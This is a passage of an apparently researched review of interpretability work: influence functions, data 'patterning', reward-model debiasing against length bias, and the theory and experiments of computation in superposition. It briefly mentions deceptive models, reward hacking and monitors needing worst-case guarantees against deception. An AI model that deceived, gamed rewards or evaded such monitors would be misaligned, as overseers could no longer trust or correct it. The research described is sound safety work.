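Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the BIF is −∇φ · (H + γI)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ, where γ is the stiffness of the spring and I is the identity matrix. This is the classical formula with damping, a common fix for Hessians that have no inverse. If γ is much larger than the loss's curvature in every direction, H has little effect and the leading term is approximately proportional to ∇φ · ∇ℓ. This is GradSim, the crudest method in their comparison, which only checks whether two gradients point the same way.

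To test accuracy, they retrained a network many times on random subsets of the data and scored how well each method had predicted the ranking of the test losses, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 2 million parameters | BIF and EK-FAC about equal | EK-FAC about 5 times faster |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | BIF 0.110, EK-FAC 0.221, GradSim 0.198 | Not the focus of this test |
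| Largest Pythia models tested | No retraining test | BIF about 100 times faster |

On images, the BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. Both methods beat GradSim, but scores varied substantially between random seeds. On the language model, the BIF scored 0.110, which was half of EK-FAC's score and lower than GradSim's, even though it was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it.

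The BIF's hundredfold speed advantage was measured in a setting where nobody has checked its accuracy by retraining. The advantage also depends on the number of queries. The test spread EK-FAC's fitting time over only 18 queries and 400 training sequences, and with enough queries EK-FAC would become the faster method. One clear advantage of the BIF is that it can efficiently estimate the influence of every token on every other token. In Pythia-2.8B it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". For a developer who wants to know which documents caused a language model's behaviour, these results favour EK-FAC if there is enough compute for its fitting phase.

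### Patterning: solving for the data

Wang and Murfet turn the measurement around. If χ is a table with a row for each observable and a column for each piece of training data, then a small change dh in the data changes the observables by

dμ = χ dh

up to a constant. Patterning starts from a desired dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more pieces of data than observables, so many solutions exist. Patterning takes the smallest, dh = χ†dμ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. The developer then retrains on the changed data and checks whether the observables moved as intended.

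In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer by reweighting tokens along the direction that Baker and colleagues had found. They gave the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, and trained four models with each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and ended up stronger. Models with the normal weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The weight of 0 also affected how the network responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

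The second experiment is more relevant to alignment because it concerns two algorithms that agree on all the training data. The networks had to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly formed. One algorithm, Equal-Count, accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The other, Nested, also requires them to nest properly, so it rejects `))((`. Researchers can tell which one a network has learned by testing it on strings that only Equal-Count accepts. A network that has learned Equal-Count scores near 0 on these strings, and one that has learned Nested scores near 1.

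The free energy formula suggests how to choose between the two algorithms. Both fit the training data perfectly, so a Bayesian learner with enough data would prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise one algorithm's LLC much more than the other's. Using 30 trained networks, they identified two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(()())))`, are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings contain nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but when read from left to right, the closing ones are ahead for more of the string than the opening ones are. Both algorithms reject both types, so adding these strings to the training data doesn't reveal which algorithm is right.

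Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean score of retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

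The "almost nested" result is the best advance prediction in this line of work. The theory predicted which LLC would rise and which algorithm training would then disfavor, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings shifted the networks as intended, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear approximation.

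Both experiments used training without the change as the control. Neither compared patterning with ordinary data selection, so they show that patterning works but not that it is needed. A short script could find repeated token pairs and reweight them, which would very likely affect induction heads. For the parentheses, one could add strings on which Nested networks have a much higher loss than Equal-Count networks, or the reverse, without posterior sampling. Simple edits had visible effects in Wang and Murfet's own side experiments. When they collapsed runs of spaces in the training text, the structure those runs had formed in a map of the network's susceptibilities broke up. When they then lengthened runs of closing curly brackets, a similar structure appeared for brackets. They chose both edits by looking at the map, without solving any equation.

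The parentheses experiment also required trained examples of both algorithms and a test that distinguished them. Steering a model away from deception would require something equivalent, such as an honest model and a deceptive one with the same training performance.

### Debiasing a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried patterning on a practical problem, using a model about 3,000 times larger. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, partly because people chose such answers slightly more often in the training data. A language model trained on these scores can learn to pad its answers.

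Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. They measured the bias with the benchmark RM-Bench. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in Normal the styles match, and in Hard the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. They used the losses on these three groups as the observables and aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. Solving for the data gave each pair a weight. In the 5.3 percent of pairs where the weight was negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A second version used 15 observables, which were the Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each of five kinds of question.

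The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. SteerRM is a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model, and its results come from a different model, based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 observables | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
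| Patterning, 15 observables | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Weights based only on length (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −4.9 | −9.4 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | Not reported |

With three observables, the reward model lost almost exactly as much accuracy on Easy comparisons as it gained on Hard ones. Some loss is inevitable, because length indicates the right answer on Easy comparisons. But accuracy on Normal comparisons, where style doesn't help, didn't improve, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content.

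It also became much worse at recognising good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy comparisons of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. An advantage of working through the data is that a developer can read the pairs that caused a side effect and test the explanation.

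The baseline comparisons are weaker evidence for patterning than they appear. The length-only method shows that patterning does more than penalise length at the same overall strength. Wang and colleagues chose patterning's target and strength from a sweep, but they ran the length-only method at a single setting and acknowledge that a different one might have struck a better balance. SteerRM did about as well as the 15-observable version, and its best reported gain on Hard, 13.2 points on another model, is close to patterning's 14.2. SteerRM requires no training, whereas patterning required about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips to estimate the susceptibilities, followed by a full retraining for each target. Collecting better data can improve performance far more. A Llama-based model of similar size, trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs, reached 93.5 percent on Hard, compared with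 56.6 percent for the patterned model.

Gradient similarity is the most informative baseline that Wang and colleagues left out. They used a spring of γ = 50,000 with nβ = 300, so the loss outweighs the spring only in directions where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 167. If few directions are that sharply curved, the susceptibilities may be close to plain products of gradients. Computing those products would take one gradient for each training pair, while the sampler had to evaluate every pair at 100 draws in each of four chains. They also did not compare patterning with weights from EK-FAC.

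Another limit on the theory's role is that it supplied only the direction in which to change the data. The weights changed the data far too much for the linear approximation to be reliable, and Wang and colleagues say that the success of such large changes is an empirical finding, "not a consequence of the theory".

That direction did transfer to other models. Weights computed once on the 9B model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, SteerRM gained 5.7 points on a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B and 9.2 points on one built on Llama. A developer with several models from one family could therefore run the sampling on just one of them.

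The safety evidence so far concerns a bias towards long answers and an accidental increase in the preference for refusals. Both matter to developers and are easy to measure. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to judge the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither was a fully independent test. They haven't trained a language model against the corrected reward model to see whether its answers improve. They expect sycophancy and reward hacking (earning high scores without doing what the developers wanted) to be harder to specify, because both are more closely tied to real signs of quality.

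Timaeus had set itself a deadline of February 2026 to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models. By then, patterning had worked only in very small transformers. Seven months later, researchers who had moved to Resolution produced the reward-model result, using an open model released in 2024.

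## Computation in superposition: what the mathematics says is possible

Researchers who use singular learning theory measure trained networks, whereas theorists of superposition ask what a network of a given size could compute and how it would have to organise that computation.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Suppose a layer has D neurons, and each feature has a fixed direction that the network adds to the layer's activations whenever the feature is on. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. If all the directions are at right angles, no feature affects another's reading, but a D-dimensional space can contain at most D such directions.

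The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* exceeded this limit only when features were rarely on. One network had two dimensions for five features. It stored only the two most important features when features were common, but all five when they were rare, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Overlapping directions interfere with each other. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) includes a small example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart.

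| Features on | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | −1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is on, ReLU, a common activation function, recovers it exactly by setting negative readings to zero. When two are on, we can still tell which they are, but each reads at half its strength. When all three are on, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when nothing is on.

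Computing in superposition is harder. In a layer where each feature has its own dimension, a neuron can detect "A and B" by adding the two readings and subtracting 1, since the sum is 2 if both are on and 1 if only one is. In the plane those sums are 1 and ½, so the same neuron never fires. A different bias would fix this, but the gap between the two sums would still be half as large as before.

No arrangement avoids interference. For m features in D dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (m − D)/(D(m − 1)), which is ¼ in the example. For large m this minimum is about 1/D, so with 10,000 dimensions a typical overlap is 0.01. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05 percent of the minimum in their tests. All 40 released decoder matrices they examined, most from sparse autoencoders, were further from it than random directions were. Coming close to the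 minimum is therefore not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement.

Interference between features is manageable when the features are rarely active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) distinguishes inputs where only one of two features is active from inputs where both are. If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, independently, the first case occurs on about 2 percent of inputs and the second on 0.01 percent. A ReLU can remove much of the interference in the first case, and the second is rare enough that it hardly matters. Removing the interference does require a nonlinearity, however. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), two very rare features can be recovered almost perfectly from one dimension with a ReLU readout, but a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

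### Why computing costs more than storing

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension D, so storing many features takes relatively few dimensions. The directions can be random, and they contain no information about how the features relate to each other. A network that computes with features has to keep that information in its weights.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) turns this into a lower bound with a counting argument. For example, a network might take 1,000 features and output the AND of each pair in a list of 10,000 pairs, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying each entry takes about 19 bits and specifying the list takes about 189,000 bits. Different lists need different weights, so at 8 bits per weight, almost any list requires about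 23,600 weights, which would fit in a square matrix of width 154.

In general, computing M outputs requires on the order of √(M log M) neurons, assuming a fixed number of layers and fixed precision. Equivalently, D neurons can compute at most about D²/log D features, although they can store exponentially many. The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network makes errors on some inputs. It also limits how far a network can be compressed without losing some of the functions it could compute.

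A width of 154 is far below 10,000, so the bound leaves plenty of room for superposition. Showing that a network can get close to that width requires an explicit construction.

### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task it calls universal AND. The network receives m features, of which at most k are on, and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which requires 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

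Their solution gives each feature a random sparse binary code, meaning a random list of neurons that it feeds with weight 1. Each neuron counts its active inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive. It therefore outputs 0 if one input is on and 1 if any two are. To check whether features A and B are both on, we average the outputs of the neurons on both lists.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature feeds a given neuron with probability 0.05. Each feature then feeds about 500 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 25. Each neuron receives about 50 features, so it is shared by about 1,225 pairs. If only features A and B are on, the average over the neurons they share is exactly 1. If only A and C are on, the average over those same neurons should be 0 but is about 0.05, because about one in twenty of them also receives C. If A is on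 with four features other than B, the average is about 0.2.

With more neurons, the codes can be sparser while every pair still shares enough neurons, and the error falls roughly as 1/√D. For a fixed k and a maximum error ε, the necessary width grows only as the eighth power of log m. Because that power is so high, the formula gives a smaller width than one neuron per pair only above roughly 400,000 features, if we set the unknown constant to 1 and ε to 0.1. The example does much better because it doesn't guarantee a small error for every pair.

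This result is consistent with the lower bound because a universal AND network makes the AND of every pair readable, so it doesn't have to encode a choice of pairs. The reader chooses which pairs to read out, and the network's width doesn't include the weights of those readouts.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of any two features A and B readable. In some neurons the weights from A and B have the same sign, and in others they have opposite signs. Adding the outputs of the first group and subtracting those of the second gives zero on average unless A and B are both on.

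### Why deep networks need error correction

Small errors are tolerable in a single layer, but a neuron in the next layer adds up readings from many features, nearly all of them inactive. If 50 inactive features feed into a neuron and each reads 0.05 instead of 0, the errors add up to 2.5, which is more than the signal. Over several layers, the error can grow exponentially.

Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each computing layer. It reads each feature and writes +1 or −1 to a random set of neurons assigned to it. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs. This removes any error below a third, so a neuron at 1.2 goes back to 1.

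The rounding fails if a neuron's noise exceeds that, or if too many active features write to the same neuron. The noise grows with the number of features per neuron, so correction works only if m is less than about D^1.5. A network of width m^(2/3) can satisfy this condition.

Correction also needs a margin between the inputs where a feature is on and those where it is off. A flat boundary between them is not enough, because inputs may lie arbitrarily close to it. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that are separable in this weak sense, but no single further layer can make their AND separable.

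Adler and Shavit compute only a chosen list of M pairs of features. They assign a random code to each output instead of each input. Both features in a pair feed the neurons in that pair's code, where the network adds the signals and subtracts 1. This works badly for a feature that belongs to many pairs, because it would feed almost every neuron. For features in more than M^(1/4) pairs, they use one code per input, and they need a third method for pairs with one feature of each kind. Averaging over each code and then thresholding removes the noise completely.

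The table drops logarithmic factors from the first three widths.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, each input on its own dimension | 1/ε² | At most k features on, with k fixed |
| All pairs, inputs in superposition | √m/ε² in the theorem, m^(2/3) in the abstract | Same |
| Many layers of m gates each | m^(2/3)·k² | At most k gates on per layer, a correction layer after each computing layer, a negligible share of inputs may fail |
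| Chosen list of M pairs, no errors | √M · log M | At most 2 features on |
| Lower bound for a chosen list | √(M log M) | Fixed depth and precision, outputs in a set order |

Hänni and colleagues proved the first three results, and Adler and Shavit proved the other two. The last construction is within a factor of √log M of the best possible, but we can infer little from this about networks of realistic size. For a million gates, if the constants are 1, the lower bound is about 3,700 neurons and Adler and Shavit's construction needs about 13,800. The expression m^(2/3) is 10,000 before including its logarithms and the factor of k². Adler and Shavit's construction also needs about k·2^k·log m times as many neurons if k features can be on, and k·2^k alone exceeds 10,000 for ten features.

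### Circuits in superposition

Real networks presumably run multi-step procedures, not just single gates. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) proposed a design for fitting many small networks, or circuits, into one large network with fewer neurons than the circuits have in total. In *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq explain that the original calculations mishandled how errors pass from layer to layer, and that the errors grow too large under that design.

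Their corrected version fits T circuits of width d into a network of width D, with at most k circuits active on any input. It copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons, and any two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron.

In the first layer, active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits act on this leak and send it back to the active ones as noise. Because these weights are present even when their circuits are inactive, the noise depends on all T circuits. This is also why computing requires more resources than storing.

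Left alone, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that a small leak cannot switch an inactive circuit on. Noise then gets through only at neurons that an active circuit is using, and the typical error at layer l is about

√((l − 1)·k·T·d²/D²)

For example, with D = 10,000, d = 10, k = 5 and T = 2,000, 20,000 small neurons share 10,000 large ones. The typical error is about 0.1 at the second layer and 0.3 at the tenth. Without suppression, an initial error of 0.07 would grow by 41 percent per layer and reach about 1.6 by the tenth, which would overwhelm the signal.

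The capacity that follows is

T ≈ D²/(k²d²)

up to logarithms. Since each circuit has about d² weights per layer, the circuits together can't have more weights than the large network. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument, although Linsefors and Bushnaq got there by tracking noise.

The corrected mathematics still leaves out what it takes to make a circuit robust. When Linsefors built a small example by hand, she found that several vague assumptions about the circuits mattered in practice. According to a discussion of the later hand-built model in *Rotations in Superposition*, that model spread each on-indicator over only six pairs of neurons because using more would have made the circuits overlap too much.

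### Average error and reliability

A network with a small average error can still make serious errors on particular inputs. In the earlier universal-AND network with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, pairs of features share 25 neurons on average, but the pair that shares the fewest, out of 499,500, probably shares only five or six. If features A and B share six, about two of the other 998 features will, by chance, feed at least three of those six neurons. When one of these features is on together with A, the reading for "A and B" is at least 0.5, even though B is off. Someone who knows the weights could choose this input deliberately.

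An average also hides how errors are distributed over inputs. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs. If the network gets each pair wrong on one input in a million, it makes 50 errors per input on average. Those errors could be spread over almost all inputs, or they could all occur on the same one in a million inputs.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate the network width needed to meet each of two standards. Under the first, the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero. Under the second, the probability that every output is correct must approach one. A network that meets the first also meets the second, but not necessarily the other way round, because errors cluster. The outputs for all pairs that include an input A use the same reading of A, so one bad reading can spoil many outputs. A few rare cases with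 many errors can therefore keep the expected number high even when every output is correct in almost all cases.

The two geometries, a ball and a box, describe the worst interference for any pair. If the pairs' errors were independent, the extremes would lie on a circle, or on a sphere for gates with more inputs. Because the pairs share readings, the extremes lie within a rectangle inside that circle. For pairs with one feature on, the worst case is the worst reading of an active feature plus the worst reading of an inactive one.

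For a million features with 20 on, their formulas give these approximate widths:

| Standard | Threshold halfway between yes and no | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches zero | 5,380 | 3,430 |
| Every output is probably correct | 4,750 | 3,180 |

At this size, moving the threshold reduces the width more than changing the standard does. If log k is negligible compared with log m, the four widths, read across the rows, approach 16, 4, 8 and 2 times k log m, so changing the standard changes the width by a factor of two.

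Li and colleagues assume random directions and random inputs, so neither standard protects against an input chosen to cause a failure. Hänni and colleagues bound the universal-AND error on every allowed input, but their result for deep circuits lets a negligible share of inputs fail. In the example with 2,000 circuits, Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that the worst error at the second layer is about 0.6, compared with a typical error of 0.1. A developer who wants a monitor to work against a deceptive model needs a worst-case guarantee, which a low average error doesn't provide.

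### Predictions about trained networks

These constructions all show what weights could do, but not that gradient descent finds such weights. They also assume that features are sparse and either on or off. Hänni and colleagues say that their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Still, researchers can look for the consequences of these models.

One prediction is that a layer of width D computes with at most about D² features, or 16 million for a layer 4,000 wide. Hänni and colleagues therefore expect sparse autoencoders to work better on downstream tasks if the number of features they look for grows with the square of the layer's width. The predicted limit is hard to refute because nobody has a full count of the features in a large model. The limit also depends on the number of weights, which is a reason to look for mechanisms by decomposing the parameters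 as well as the activations.

The result about random layers implies that a linear probe can detect a combination of features even if the network never uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest this may explain why Marks (2024) found that probes could read arbitrary XORs (one property or the other, but not both) from language models. The explanation came after the finding, so it doesn't count as a prediction, but the result is a practical reason for caution about treating a successful probe as evidence of what a model is computing.

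If networks correct errors, small changes to their activations should barely affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) reported such plateaus in GPT-2 small, and Hänni and colleagues call them weak evidence for error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel reported the plateaus before the 2024 paper appeared, and a network could have them for other reasons.

Linsefors and Bushnaq make the most testable prediction. They tentatively expect each circuit to use only a small share of a layer's neurons, because every neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through. They don't expect neurons to fire rarely, since several active neurons can combine to produce a flat response. Linsefors and Bushnaq say a test of the prediction should use more than one computing layer or add noise to the inputs, because the largest errors begin at the second layer and a one-layer toy network doesn't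 need to suppress them. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments, one-layer networks learned sparsely connected circuits only when she added noise. This is consistent with *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, in which a trained model learned a dense circuit where every neuron helps compute every output.

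## Computation in superposition: what trained networks were found to do

Researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and examined what the networks learned, to see whether gradient descent produces anything like the theorists' constructions. In the first prominent case, the network's apparent success came from something other than computation in superposition.

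### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues (2025) designed the task while developing a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network receives 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between −1 and 1. For each input x, it must output ReLU(x) + x. It has 50 ReLU neurons and a residual connection, which carries the inputs directly to the output. With one neuron per function, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly but would have to ignore the other 50. Ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is nonzero, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, and Braun and colleagues concluded that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

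Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident of the design. The network places the 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and reads the outputs along the same directions. Random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03 in a space of this size, so the residual connection delivers each input with a little of the other 99 mixed in. It delivers (I − M)x instead of x, where M is a matrix of small numbers that come from the overlaps. The neurons therefore have to supply

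ReLU(x) + Mx

and they can reduce the loss by fitting the mixing term Mx without computing any extra ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain one-layer network directly on this target so that they could vary M. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. They also trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it. Its advantage disappeared immediately, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and random matrices worked about as well as the original one. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions that M amplifies most.

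Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues also never fully explained how the network uses the mixing. The network they built from M alone beat 0.083 but did not match the trained one. Still, if the advantage had come from superposition, it should have remained after M was removed.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

Heimersheim, who had worked on both earlier studies, returned to the task in July 2026. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the network had to output only ReLU(x). When trained on squared error, it still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily.

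For example, suppose a network can either compute one function exactly and ignore another, missing it by 1, or share its neurons between the two and miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 if it ignores a function and 1.28 if it shares, so ignoring is better. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing is better by that measure.

With the fourth power, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The same happened with all the other exponents tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

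They could then read the solution off the weights. Each input feeds strongly into its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, with weights of around 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are slightly negative, around −0.02, so a positive input on its own leaves those neurons off. Every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords share only about half a neuron on average. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudo-inverse of the input weights, so they roughly undo the first step. Each output mainly adds up the neurons in its own codeword. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81 percent of their correct values, which reduces leakage into the outputs of inactive inputs.

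To test whether the codewords identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's codeword, for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length. In every case, the strongest output was the one for the new codeword. The network therefore identifies an input by which neurons fire, and exactly how strongly each one fires hardly matters.

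They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: a weight for neurons in the codeword, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The table shows the fourth-power loss of this version and several others, relative to the trained network's.

| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords with three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords with evenly shared neurons and small overlaps, with three numbers | 1.12 |
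| Random codewords with three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant offset for the rest | About 26 |
| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | About 28 |

The 28-fold gap depends on the choice of loss, because the fourth power most heavily penalises a network that makes a few large errors. Gradient descent on the squared error still leads to the network that ignores half the functions. Language models train on a different loss and do far more varied tasks, so we can't infer from this experiment which kind of solution they would learn.

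Some of the trained network's advantage remains unexplained. Its codeword weights are not all equal, and the network performs worse when they are forced to be. Neurons that belong to more codewords have lower weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights for a designed code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. The output weights also differ slightly from a pseudo-inverse, and nobody has explained why.

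Hänni and colleagues had proposed sparse binary codes for computing in superposition two years earlier. They had not claimed that training would produce such codes, so the match is at most a partial success for prediction. It is also loose, because their networks compute ANDs of on-or-off features and use extra layers to correct errors, while the trained network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs in a single layer.

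### Other tasks and other codes

Binary codes have appeared in at least one other trained network. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, Gibson (2026) found them in a network that had to identify which inputs were on, regardless of their size. Almost the same details remain unexplained in both networks.

Results are more mixed for pairwise ANDs, the task that theorists have analysed most closely. Newgas (2025) trained a network on the universal AND task and found the dense circuit mentioned earlier, in which every neuron contributes to every output. The main construction of Hänni and colleagues uses sparse codes instead. However, Shi and colleagues report that Adler and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on chosen lists of ANDs and found patterns in the signs of the weights that suggest routing by output, which Adler and Shavit had used in their construction. The constructions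 are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about a trained network, but researchers still have to check them against its weights.

Borobia and colleagues replicated the effect of the loss more widely. They trained 400 small networks and measured how many features could be on at once before some feature became impossible to read reliably with any linear rule. With the fourth power, this limit rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks got wider, while with the squared error it stayed at 1. Before training the widest networks, they recorded a forecast of 10.79 based on the three smaller widths, and they then measured 10.51. The forecast was good, but it extrapolates a measured trend and is little evidence about whether the constructions describe what networks learn. The networks' advantage over untrained random codes also shrank with width, from 42 to 18 percent.

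### Looking for error correction in language models

According to theory, a deep network computing in superposition has to remove small errors between layers without removing the features. It should therefore respond more to a disturbance along a feature than to one in a generic direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

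They disturbed the activations at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Small disturbances had little effect, but beyond a certain size the effect grew quickly. They measured this breaking point for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two, then fitted

|a|^p + |b|^p = 1

Here a and b are the parts of the disturbance along each direction, each divided by that direction's breaking point. If p = 2, a mixture reaches its breaking point at the same size as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture has to be bigger, as we would expect from a network that suppresses mixtures but stays responsive to features.

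Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of candidate: differences between average activations on contrasting prompts (such as sentences about "he" and "she"), directions from a sparse autoencoder, and directions found by searching for large effects on later layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for contrasting prompts, about 2.2 for the other two, and about 2.0 for three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired prompts. The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models, and p fell steadily towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the candidates.

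This effect is small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to be about 5 percent larger than a pure direction to cross the threshold, compared with 41 percent if each direction had a completely independent threshold. The measurements may understate the effect, because the candidate directions probably only approximate real features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones.

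This result matches a prediction by Hänni and colleagues, who had argued in 2024 that error correction must favour feature directions. However, they did not predict a value for p, and a network without superposition could produce the same result. If each feature had its own neuron with a threshold, pure feature directions would also cross the threshold before mixtures did. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest another explanation, in which the model pushes unusual activations back towards their normal range without correcting individual features. They also searched for directions with high p, but their preliminary results included many directions that did not otherwise behave like features, so the measurement cannot yet be used to find features.

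Nobody has yet shown that a language model computes more functions than it has neurons. Researchers have shown this only for toy networks, where they can count the functions and inspect the code. In language models, they have found a weak preference for certain directions, which computation in superposition would require but other mechanisms could also produce.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

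Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in a network's weights by writing its parameters as a sum of components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain that in a good decomposition, each component should be simple, the network should need only a few components for any given input, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output.

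The condition "in any combination" is needed because the effects of active components can cancel. Suppose one component raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused components at once would count them as unused. Removing either one alone would change the output by 3, which shows that both are active.

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. It uses attributions, which estimate how much each component contributes to the output. Every component is as large as the whole network, so the method is impractical for big models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published later that year, uses much smaller components, each a rank-one matrix that reads along one direction and writes along another. A second network predicts which components matter for each input,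 and training removes random amounts of the others to check that the output stays the same. Researchers have applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces. It also penalises pieces that are needed on many inputs, because such a piece may combine several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text.

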